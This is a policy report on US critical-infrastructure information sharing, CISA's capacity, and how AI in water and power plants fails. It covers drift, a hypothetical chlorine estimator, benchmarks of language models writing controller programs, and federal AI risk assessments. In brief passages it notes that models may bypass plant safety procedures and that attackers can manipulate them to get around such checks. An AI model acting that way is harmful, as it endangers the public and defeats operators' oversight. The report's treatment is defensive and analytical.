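- Another stopgap then moved the expiry to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

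The law was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days. On 8 December, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026).

The law has wide support. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously to renew it until 2035. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing for the liability protections to continue.

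Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main obstacle. He wants any long renewal to include an amendment that stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA's past work on online content, and a Democratic colleague accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee. A long renewal therefore looks more likely than before, though the new Congress would still have to pass it.

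### Whether operators share once they have legal protection

According to the Congressional Research Service, voluntary coordination is based on the premise that industry will be more willing to invest in the resilience of the whole system if there are fewer obstacles to sharing information and more trust. For this to work, operators have to share what they know, agencies have to turn it into useful analysis, and operators then have to spend money that their own business interests would not justify.

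The best evidence that legal protection matters is that the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its findings after CIPAC ended, and withheld them until DHS could restore legal protections. Other industries described similar caution. Requests for protection would be weaker evidence, because companies benefit from protection against lawsuits and would probably ask for it whether or not it changed their behaviour.

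Uncertainty over the 2015 law seems to have had a milder effect. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that had not yet started. His remark is weak evidence about the law's value, because short extensions kept the law in force for most of the period. It is also one person's view of companies that had already joined an alliance to share information.

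Operators also have commercial reasons to stay silent, and legal protection does little to address them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its 2019 report *Good Governance for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, warned that operators may hide weaknesses if they expect to have to pay for repairs once others know. It also described free-riding, where a company benefits from what others disclose without risking any information of its own. If the water utility in the example reports its flaw, it may have to replace the software, while neighbouring utilities can use the warning without disclosing anything themselves.

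The food and agriculture industry set up an ISAC in 2002 and closed it in 2008 because too few companies used it. A successor opened in 2023 under the information technology sector's ISAC.

Political scientists Peter May and Chris Koski (2013) found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities working on infrastructure protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, these communities were strongest where a trade association was strong and its members faced a specific threat that could hurt each of them. Banks have an obvious reason to share information because thieves attack them constantly. A water utility has much less reason to coordinate with others over a forecasting model that might fail in an unusual summer.

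Legal protection therefore seems necessary for some of the most sensitive exchanges, but not enough to get companies to share regularly when they see little benefit. Regulation may encourage them to share. The Congressional Research Service notes that oil and gas companies have been most active in voluntary partnerships in heavily regulated parts of the business, such as offshore drilling. There do not appear to be comparable partnerships in the less regulated onshore business. Offshore accidents can also be enormous, so the size of the risk may explain part of the difference.

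### Whether agencies can turn reports into useful analysis

GAO reviewed the lead agencies' work in 2023, before the recent cuts. Agency officials told GAO that they had trouble seeing their sectors' security problems and assessing risk, partly because participation was voluntary and partly because they had "limited or no dedicated resources." The law gave agencies such as EPA and HHS the duties of a lead agency, but not necessarily the staff to carry them out.

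CISA, which is supposed to support the others, has since lost capacity itself. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed these reductions, as the Congressional Research Service set them out:

| | Fiscal 2025 | Requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's total budget | $2.87 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Full-time employees | 3,294 | 2,324 |
| Risk analysis, including work with lead agencies | $134 million | $36 million |
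| Engagement with operators and other partners | $100 million | $38 million |

The request would also have cut one budget line for CyberSentry from $20 million to $5 million. The programme monitors participating operators' networks for intruders, covering both operational technology and office systems.

These figures are proposals, and Congress resisted some of them. In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would give CISA $2.6 billion. But employees were already leaving in spring 2025, when press reports described a wave of resignations that could eventually affect a third of the workforce. A gap in DHS's funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026 also disrupted ordinary work with industry, and CISA had to reschedule public meetings on the incident reporting rule (CISA, 2026).

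The Congressional Research Service found that the budget request would largely keep the money for collecting mandatory incident reports but reduce or end various programmes for analysing them and sharing the results. After such cuts, an agency could receive reports of the same faulty software from a water utility and a hospital and never connect them.

Operators also report receiving less information. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities it records. He blamed both on shortages of staff and money. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House formed a task force on AI security in 2026 without CISA.

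CISA's response is to hire people who can work across sectors. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said in September 2026 that he needed staff who could "pivot from day to day". *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that a memo Andersen sent to senior staff in November listed risky dependencies between kinds of infrastructure among the agency's concerns. That makes a reasonable case for generalists, since someone who deals with both water and power utilities is more likely to notice that both have bought the same AI model.

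A generalist at CISA may be less able to judge whether the model's advice on chlorine is dangerous. In principle they can ask the lead agency's specialists, but GAO's 2023 findings suggest that some lead agencies have few to spare. In the eight sectors that CISA leads itself, there may be no other federal team whose job is to know the whole sector.

### Whether operators invest beyond their own interest

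In its 2013 national plan for infrastructure protection, DHS argued that active partnership could persuade companies to "go beyond what is in their commercial interest". Persuading them is difficult because an operator usually bears only part of the cost of its own failure.

In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened gas distribution across the state. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats, and car factories stopped production. Consumers Energy, the utility that owned the station, lost equipment and business, but other companies and the public also suffered. No attacker was involved. The utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting procedure dangerous.

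An example with invented figures shows why costs that fall on customers matter for investment. Suppose an unsafe dosing model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost a water utility $2 million and its customers $30 million. An annual test that removed the risk would save the utility an average of $20,000 a year and its customers $300,000. If the test costs $100,000, it is worth doing for the town as a whole, but the utility loses $80,000 a year if it pays.

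In a survey of companies reviewed by the Congressional Research Service, James Hayes and Charles Ebinger (2011) found that companies' own cost-benefit calculations had the most influence on how much they invested in reducing risk, though a sense of social duty had some effect. Many operators thought that the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities. The survey is old and concerned terrorism, so its results may not carry over to AI. But a utility would have much the same incentive to underinvest if it expected someone else to pay for the consequences of a bad AI model.

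The OECD's comparison of national policies similarly found that voluntary partnerships do not necessarily give operators enough incentive to invest what governments' resilience targets require. Most developed countries add mandates in certain sectors, particularly where an accident could be catastrophic, as with nuclear plants and gas pipelines. May and Koski considered collaboration more suitable when harm stays contained and falls on the company that could have prevented it. A local forecasting tool might meet that description, but a model that two hundred utilities use does not.

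The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure offers some evidence to the contrary. AT&T, Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, JPMorgan Chase and other companies set it up in February 2026 to improve coordination and prepare for a major crisis. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) links the group to operators' loss of faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The group announced an expansion in September (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026).

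The alliance shows that large companies will organise themselves without a federal order. But banks cannot operate without electricity and telephone lines, so they have a strong commercial reason to plan with the companies that supply them. The alliance is therefore not clear evidence that companies will invest beyond their self-interest. Small water utilities have much less money and staff for such work, and a group led by national corporations may not know which software those utilities run.

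### The defenders' evidence and the lack of measurement

Defenders of voluntary coordination can point to participants who valued it. In February 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include many states' chief election officials, wrote to DHS in support of CISA's election work. It praised the agency's cybersecurity services, polling place inspections, help during incidents and classified briefings. It also praised the elections ISAC and the council that brought officials together. When the government nearly stopped funding the vulnerabilities catalogue in April 2025, industry and public bodies objected so strongly that the government renewed the contract. Space companies founded an ISAC in 2019, although the government does not count space as a sector.

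Voluntary work can also inform later rules. The councils in all 16 sectors helped write plans describing their industries, and nearly a decade later CISA used those plans to decide which companies its incident reporting rule should cover. A regulator that knows nothing about a sector at the start would probably write a worse rule.

This is good evidence that people want the services, but some of the services are free, and participants may value a briefing that changes nothing in their plants. Judging whether coordination works would require knowing whether operators who took part fixed more weaknesses, or had fewer or shorter failures, than similar operators who did not.

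The government has collected little evidence on whether its voluntary partnerships with infrastructure operators work. GAO told Congress in 2014 that DHS did not systematically record why companies accepted or declined its security surveys, or whether the companies made improvements afterwards. In 2023 GAO found that EPA was the only lead agency with procedures for tracking whether its efforts were effective. In 2018 DHS proposed a more useful study, a survey of electricity companies to see whether those that were aware of electromagnetic hazards and had contact with its information-sharing programmes spent more on protection. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that DHS had carried out the study, and says rigorous studies of the partnerships are scarce.

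Operators went without CIPAC's protections for about sixteen months before ANCHOR-CI replaced it. Researchers could have measured what changed in that time if DHS had published how many warnings each sector shared beforehand and how soon operators acted on them. Instead, the main evidence available is what industry representatives told reporters, and they had an interest in getting the protections back.

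## What AI does inside operational technology and how it fails

An operator can report a faulty AI system only after someone notices the fault, and how soon that happens depends a good deal on what the system does. A forecasting system predicts quantities such as tomorrow's demand for water. An advisory system suggests actions and leaves the decision to the operator. Other systems send commands directly to equipment, such as a pump or a breaker, without waiting for a person to approve them.

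### Forecasting, advising and acting

In March 2025 Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, used outage prediction models to get crews ready before a storm. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI in electricity transmission and distribution for Idaho National Laboratory, cites this case. Utilities can use similar models to predict which transformers may overload in a heatwave. A wrong forecast may leave crews waiting in the wrong town, but it does not operate any switches. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with Australia's cyber agency and other partners, places predictive maintenance at level 3 of the plant network, where the site stores its past readings.

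The guidance also places advice to operators at level 3. The California Independent System Operator, which oversees most of the state's grid, has been piloting an assistant called Genie for managing outages. Its operators traditionally read through many free-form outage reports, often under time pressure, to work out how each outage affects the grid. Genie uses a language model, machine learning and fixed rules to pick out the relevant details, match them with weather and equipment data, and summarise the result in ordinary language. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool called aLLarMa that ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a federal energy laboratory's similar tool, which runs its model on local computers.

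Entergy Louisiana uses smart meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure, and its system can reroute power and isolate faults automatically. Stewart and colleagues repeat a report that the system has prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. Because the system also sends crews to replace weak transformers, these figures do not measure the effect of the automatic commands alone. They also depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Commands to switches operate at levels 0 to 2, close to the equipment. According to CISA, some modern controllers at level 1 run small models that balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state.

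A product's label may not show which kind of system it is. If the pump schedule automatically follows the town's demand forecast, the forecast becomes a command, even when the supplier sells the product as a forecasting tool.

Surveys suggest that forecasting and monitoring are much more common than automatic control. According to L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62 percent of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53 percent use it for predictive maintenance and monitoring. In an April 2026 survey reported in T&D World's *Deloitte*, executives from 60 investor-owned utilities named inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management as their most mature uses. They described moving AI from pilot projects into daily operation.

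There is less evidence on advice and control. Tuohy's 2025 EPRI presentation, *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, described AI for automating processes and making decisions as having a "generally low level of maturity and adoption". Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that utilities still make limited use of AI for real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. The 2026 survey suggests that advisory tools may have spread since Tuohy's presentation, but it does not show the same for automatic control.

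Water utilities appear well behind electricity companies in adopting AI. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) surveyed 100 water professionals and found AI adoption in asset management "almost nonexistent". But asset management is only one use of AI, and a small survey could easily miss AI that suppliers have built into other products.

All these figures count companies that use AI for some purpose, so they do not show how many pumps or breakers depend on it. New York's utility regulator began collecting better information in September 2026, when it launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities, as Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. It will also require utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report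 their AI use* (2026). If the reports distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that controls equipment automatically, New York may learn more about how much utilities depend on AI than the surveys show.

### Model drift and the chlorine example

A supplier trains a model on data from a particular period. The plant may later change its water source or replace a pump, or a summer may be drier than any in the records. The model then applies old patterns to new conditions. It becomes less accurate, which engineers call model drift, but its output may still look normal.

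In a hypothetical example, a water utility adds chlorine to kill germs and aims for 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). It uses a learned estimator, a model that infers the chlorine level from other readings, such as flow and temperature. The estimator is accurate at first, but each week it overstates the true level by another 0.02 mg/L.

When the estimate rises to 1.02, the controller reduces the dose until the estimate returns to 1.0. The true level is then 0.98. This repeats every week, so after *t* weeks the true level is 1.0 − 0.02*t*. The plant has two alarms set to sound at 0.5 mg/L, one that reads the estimate and one that reads an independent chlorine sensor.

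| Week | Estimate (mg/L) | True chlorine (mg/L) | Alarm on the estimate | Alarm on the independent sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Silent | Silent |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Silent | Silent |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Silent | Sounds |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Silent | Still sounding if nobody has acted |

The controller works as designed, but it acts on a wrong estimate and so disinfects the water too weakly. Without the independent sensor, the control-room screen would show 1.0 in week 40 while the water contained a fifth of the intended chlorine. Whoever was legally at fault, the engineering mistake would be letting the alarm and the controller depend on the same estimate.

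The statistical checks that CISA suggests for flagging outliers in a maintenance model's predictions would also find nothing here, because the controller keeps the estimate flat. The utility needs to compare the estimate with a separate measurement. If staff tested a sample by hand each week and investigated any gap of 0.1 mg/L, they would find the problem in week 5, when the true level was still 0.9 mg/L. They might also notice that the plant was using less chlorine, though a manager could mistake that for an efficiency gain.

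### Other ways AI fails in a plant

Bad data can cause similar errors without any drift. If a utility's maintenance records give the date of each repair but not when the fault began, a model trained on them will detect faults too late. A sensor may also freeze and keep sending its last reading, so the model receives a steady tank level while the tank empties. An intruder can cause the same errors by changing the readings or the training data.

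Matt Wakefield of EPRI told EPRI Journal (2026) that many utility data sources are "not 100 percent accurate", including utilities' maps of their own equipment. He believes AI can still support sound decisions if utilities understand those limits and design for them. That seems reasonable for routine work, where staff can check the result, but less so for emergencies. CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in training data. A well-run plant has few near-disasters to train a model on, so the model may be least reliable in emergencies, when operators most need it.

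Faults take longer to fix when a model's output comes without a usable explanation. If a model recommends shutting down a generator and engineers cannot tell which readings led to the recommendation, they have to inspect the whole machine or decide whether to ignore the warning. Accident investigators face the same difficulty. Developers sell tools that try to explain a model's decisions, but CISA considers it an open question whether these are adequate for operational technology.

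False alarms can make even an accurate model hard to use, because the faults it looks for are rare. In another hypothetical case, a utility monitors 1,000 pumps, of which 10 are about to fail. Its model flags nine of those 10, but also 5 percent of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50, so only nine of about 59 warnings are real. Staff who find a healthy pump roughly five times out of six may start to ignore real warnings too. The supplier can make the model less sensitive, but it will then miss more failing pumps. CISA therefore tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones.

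Operators can also lose skills they no longer practise. If software sets the pumps correctly for three years, a new operator may never have scheduled them by hand. The loss does no visible harm until the software fails, probably during unusual conditions that make manual control difficult. Stewart and colleagues see a related danger in grid planning, where AI may lead people to stop understanding the system it depends on.

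Some failures bypass a safety process that would have prevented the harm. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reactor that has lost cooling. A language model may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that breaks a plant procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. An operator can refuse the recommendation if the model only advises, but a model with permission to change settings may skip a check that the plant's engineers expected a person to make. An attacker can also manipulate a model to get around such checks.

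The connections that AI needs can expose a plant to intruders even if the model works well. Some control devices now have built-in AI that may require internet access, and a supplier may want remote access to maintain its model. SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) surveyed 330 industry professionals. According to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, half of the incidents in the survey began with unauthorised external access, often through a third party's remote maintenance link. Fewer than 15 percent of organisations had advanced controls on remote access. The survey covers control systems generally and does not show how many of these links served AI, but an AI supplier's maintenance link would give an intruder much the same way in.

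### Experiments with language models in control systems

Most AI close to the machinery is predictive, but researchers are testing whether language models can work there too. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested six models on writing programs for programmable logic controllers like the one that runs the town's pump. Each model received a description of the devices, sensors, goal and safety constraints, then wrote a program in one attempt, without tools or corrections.

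The researchers ran each program against a simulated plant. At every step, the program read the sensors and issued commands, and the simulator calculated how the equipment would respond and returned new sensor readings. Such testing matters because a program that looks sensible can fail on real equipment. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual, the lift rises without the object it was supposed to carry.

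The benchmark has 100 tasks, which the researchers ran under different conditions to produce 473 cases. They repeated the test three times for each model. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks coordinate several functions within one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment. GPT-5.5 completed 84 percent of both easy and medium cases but only 25 percent of hard ones. The table gives the results for hard tasks in each of the two kinds of work tested, rounded to whole percentages.

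| Model | Motion control: completed | Motion control: broke a safety constraint | Material handling: completed | Material handling: broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 63% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% | 17% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 73% | 4% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 50% | 2% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 38% | 0% | 57% |

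The safety figures cover only programs that ran. A program can finish its task and still break a constraint, for example by moving equipment when it should not, so the task-completion and safety scores need separate attention. On easy tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a constraint in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Checking the programs beforehand did not reliably prevent failures. Among GPT-5.5's programs that passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs, 37 percent of cases still ended in failure or a safety violation. That check is fairly weak, but four published methods that add stages of verification, adapted for these tests, brought no consistent improvement either. In one case, the software wrote both a program and its tests, and the program passed. Both were written as if a receiving device must confirm it has an object before the gripper lets go, but in the plant the gripper must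 let go first, so the program waited forever. Similarly, the chlorine alarm fails because it shares an error with the thing it is supposed to check.

These results do not show how often such programs would fail in a water plant. The tasks come from factory work, and the simulator leaves out some physical effects, such as contact forces. An engineer would normally review a program before installing it, and newer models will probably do better. Having a model write a program in advance is safer in one respect than letting it control equipment live, because engineers can test the finished program and it stays the same until someone changes it.

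Other researchers have put language models into live control, usually with some safeguards. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that receive plant events and send commands through a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment. Further training on control tasks made the commands more accurate. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents propose a plan to recover from a fault, and a simulation tests whether it would work within the plant's limits. If the agents cannot produce a safe plan in time, the safety system takes over.

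*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports a seemingly more encouraging earlier result from Song and colleagues (2023), who got GPT-4 to control a building's temperature about as well as specially trained controllers. But a building warms up slowly, and a mistake usually causes discomfort rather than illness. The result is little evidence of how an LLM would perform in a chemical plant, where an operator may have only minutes to respond.

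Misra and colleagues propose a framework for judging a model's advice before anyone acts on it. The framework gives the model one of three levels of authority: advising only, proposing limited actions for a person to approve, or acting within fixed limits. It then tests each proposed action for sound evidence, permission and physical consequences. Failing any essential test rules out the action, however good the diagnosis was. A recommendation to wait, check a reading or call a supervisor can pass. The first release covers two kinds of plant, a stirred chemical reactor and a distillation column, so it is not yet clear how well the approach would work elsewhere.

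### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries published the joint guidance on 3 December 2025. It sets out four principles for operators:

1. Understand AI. Staff should learn how a system can fail and how to check its output. The operator and its suppliers should agree who is responsible for what over the system's life.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain. The operator should ask whether an established technology would do the job, protect its data and find out what AI its suppliers have put into their products.
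3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks. Senior managers should commit to oversight, assign roles and arrange audits. Engineers should test a system on separate equipment before connecting it to the plant.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. The operator should list its AI components, record their inputs and outputs, set safe limits and plan for failure.

The NSA, a US intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, summarises the second principle as using AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). An operator applying this principle may reasonably conclude that an ordinary level switch is good enough. CISA and its partners are firmer about language models than they are elsewhere in the guidance, saying that operators "almost certainly" should not use them for safety decisions in operational technology.

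The guidance describes a fictional operator considering AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator wants 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and insists that false alarms be rare. These are useful tests because an engineer can measure them. But the only risk listed in the case is that staff might replace equipment too early. The case omits the more dangerous error, that the model misses a failing generator and staff skip an inspection because they trust it.

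The guidance is voluntary. EPA, HHS and the Department of Energy lead sectors in which operators might use it, but they did not co-author it. Operators also cannot rely on technical standards instead. According to CISA, most international AI standards suit office systems better than plants, and AI may not meet the safety certifications that plants require. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) gives individual electric utilities a way to sort possible AI uses by consequence and readiness, but ranking the risks for a whole sector is a separate task.

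### What the safeguards cost and miss

An independent safety system gives the best protection against drift and bad data if it uses its own sensor and logic. The utility has to buy, calibrate and maintain this extra equipment, and a faulty sensor may shut down a healthy process. The system also protects only against what its designers chose to measure. The chlorine sensor sounds only after the level has fallen by half, and it would never detect an overdose unless it also had an upper limit. An independent safety system can also be attacked, as hackers showed with Trisis, malware that targeted industrial safety equipment.

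Requiring a person to approve important actions can stop a model from bypassing a procedure, but it takes staff time and slows the response. If software adjusts equipment every second, nobody can usefully approve each change. CISA warns that problems may escalate before operators notice. The safeguard also depends on people recognising bad advice, which they often fail to do.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, with and without AI suggestions. Expertise helped, but when the AI's answer was wrong, tutors who saw only that answer were still wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the online group. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions.

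Explaining an AI's recommendations may not help people catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The human-AI teams were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and stated confidence.

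Neither experiment involved plant operators, who can check a gauge or walk over to a pump. Operators lose that advantage if they see only the AI's output. CISA's advice to train staff to use other sensors, or their own senses, therefore seems more promising than asking them to examine the model's explanation more carefully.

Manual fallback lets a plant keep running when the AI stops or gives bad results. CISA recommends setting limits at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Regular practice helps operators keep their skills. Most of the cost is for training, drills and maintaining older equipment, and a utility that bought AI to save on staff may be tempted to cut all three. Fallback also can't start until someone or something detects the failure. In the chlorine example, a fallback limit on the estimate would never take effect, just as the alarm on the estimate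 never sounds.

One-way data flows mainly address the risk from new connections. The plant sends readings to a separate system where the model runs, and the model has no connection back into the control network, so an intruder who takes over the model cannot use it to reach a controller. This suits forecasting well but rules out direct control by the model, so staff have to bring its advice back into the plant. If the advice is wrong, an operator can still enter the wrong setting. Attackers can also steal the readings once they leave the plant.

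Vendor transparency helps operators find hidden AI features and connections. CISA advises them to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for details of where the models run. Contracts should let the operator switch off certain AI features. The guidance also asks suppliers to disclose signs that a model may give improper advice, even if nobody has found a security flaw. Such disclosures would cover ordinary AI failures that existing arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats handle poorly.

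Small utilities may struggle to get these terms. Stewart and colleagues note that they often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change their products, and that many adopt AI anyway so as not to miss possible savings. A component list also cannot show how well a model will work with one town's water. A supplier can disclose only the problems it knows about, and it may not learn of drift unless customers report it.

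### Zero trust in operational technology

Many networks trust any user or device that is already inside. Under zero trust, the system checks who or what is requesting access and whether the request makes sense, because an intruder may already be inside. For example, an AI supplier's account might have permission to read tank levels but not to change a pump's settings. In April 2026, CISA, the Department of Energy and three other departments and agencies published a guide to applying zero trust in plants.

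CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes how attackers can reach plant equipment as more of it is connected to office networks. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, intruders stole login credentials from office systems. If a plant's control network accepts the same credentials, an intruder can enter it from an office computer. Other attackers have compromised suppliers' software updates or used suppliers' remote access. Separate permissions for each device and supplier would limit how far such intruders could go.

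CISA and its co-authors say that operators cannot copy zero trust measures from an office unchanged. Some older devices communicate insecurely, and even scanning them for weaknesses may interrupt their operation. A brief login delay that is acceptable for email might be unacceptable for an emergency command. Plant engineers therefore need to decide with security staff which controls are safe to add.

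Zero trust is also much better suited to stopping intruders than to stopping AI failures. The drifting chlorine estimator could have a valid identity and full permission to influence the dose, so access checks would let it continue. Better records could at least help investigators afterwards. The December 2025 guidance recommends giving AI systems their own identity in the logs, to distinguish their commands from an operator's. But the zero trust guide notes that logging in operational technology is often minimal, and an older plant may have no record of who or what changed the dose.

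## Assessing AI risk sector by sector: the first round in 2024

In January 2024 the lead agencies submitted AI risk assessments for every sector, but none could be used to determine which risks were likely to do the most harm. Agencies need to know this to set priorities. A water utility can test its own chlorine estimator, but EPA has to decide whether drifting estimators across the water sector deserve more of its attention than demand forecasts that fail in heatwaves or suppliers' insecure remote connections.

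### Hazards and risks

A hazard is something that could cause harm. A risk assessment estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A list of hazards can look much like a risk assessment, especially if it is long and detailed, but readers can't use it to compare the hazards.

Suppose a utility has two AI models. One schedules pumps and occasionally makes an expensive mistake. The other sets chemical doses and could, very rarely, cause a disaster. Multiplying the yearly chance of each loss by its size gives its average cost per year. The figures are invented.

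| | Chance each year | Loss if it happens | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling mistake | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Dosing disaster | 0.1% | $500 million | $500,000 |

If staff had only a list showing that both models might fail, they might well deal with the scheduling model first, because they can expect it to make a mistake about once a decade and may remember the last one. Based on the estimates, however, the dosing model is the higher priority.

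Rough estimates can still be useful, because the dosing model remains the larger risk as long as the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. But if the engineers could only narrow the chance to between 0.001 and 1 percent, the average loss could be anything from $5,000 to $5 million, and the ranking would be a guess. Averages also don't show whether a utility could survive the loss. A utility that could absorb a $1 million loss every few years might not survive a single loss of $500 million.

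GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the agencies' assessments, divides risk into threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. For the drifting chlorine estimator, the threat might be a change in the source water. The vulnerability is an alarm that reads the same faulty estimate as the controller. The likelihood is the chance that the two together lead to under-treated water in a given year, and the impact is the illness that follows.

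GAO's exact definitions fit this case less well, because they use the language of cybersecurity. Likelihood is the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, and impact is the harm from losing information or systems, or from someone disclosing, changing or destroying information without authorisation. When a model drifts, nobody is exploiting a vulnerability, so an agency that applied the definitions literally would find it easier to score the theft of a plant's data than a weak dose of chlorine.

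### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, gave the heads of SRMAs and of agencies that regulate infrastructure 90 days to assess the potential risks of using AI in their sectors, and told them to repeat the assessment at least once a year. They had to consider how AI might make systems more vulnerable to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", so the assessments covered AI failures as well as attacks. They also had to consider remedies.

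The agencies were to send their assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security and coordinate with CISA's director, who would look for risks that affected more than one sector. Biden encouraged but did not require independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute.

Section 4.3 did not tell agencies to estimate likelihoods, so an agency that carefully listed hazards and remedies could reasonably say it had done what the president asked.

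The assessments were the first step in a longer plan. DHS had 180 days from the order's signing to write safety and security guidelines for operators, drawing on NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. White House officials then had another 240 days to coordinate steps towards making appropriate parts of the guidelines mandatory. A ranking of risks would have helped them choose which parts.

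CISA held a workshop for the lead agencies on 6 November 2023. By the end of December it had sent them a template and a guide to three categories of AI risk: attacks carried out with AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI failures. The template had sections for each agency's method, the uses and risks of AI in its sector, and ways to reduce those risks. The assessments were due by 29 January 2024. *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes the agency thanking industry for its time and comments, "particularly in light of the quick timelines".

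### What the auditors found

The nine lead agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO selected six activities from federal guidance on risk, checked the selection with outside experts and DHS, and scored each assessment on them. It published the results on 18 December 2024.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partly addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
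| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match strategies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

No assessment fully addressed all six activities. The agencies did best at describing uses of AI. One assessment, for example, reported that its sector used AI to keep infrastructure safe, find efficiencies and support decisions, and might later use it for surveillance and to protect facilities from cyberattack.

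Most assessments also described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, but only one gave the likelihood of harm. None combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk, and GAO gave all 17 its lowest score for that activity. This was strict, since most agencies had described the impacts and GAO allowed partial credit elsewhere. But knowing the impact without the likelihood doesn't help an agency decide between the dosing model and the scheduling model.

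The agencies' remedies were sensible enough, and included testing AI systems, keeping backups, installing a kill switch for a compromised system and tracking the sources of a model's data. The agencies had more trouble connecting remedies to risks. One assessment described the risks of using AI to run networks and mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable, but did not name them. Another listed defences against attacks carried out with AI without linking them to particular attacks. GAO thought this was partly because of the missing risk levels.

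GAO withheld the names of the sectors behind particular findings because the information might be sensitive, but several can be worked out from the totals it published for each sector. The assessment for government facilities left four activities unaddressed. Only four activities have any entries in the last column of the table, so this must be the assessment that identified neither risks nor remedies. Similar reasoning shows that the two assessments that did not fully describe their method were those for financial services and water.

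The Treasury's assessment of AI risk in finance scored slightly lower than EPA's assessment for water, although banks have far more money and technical staff than water utilities. EPA partly matched its remedies to risks, and the Treasury did not. The scores are coarse, and GAO checked whether each element was present, not whether the agency had got it right. Still, they suggest that something other than a sector's resources limited the quality of the assessments.

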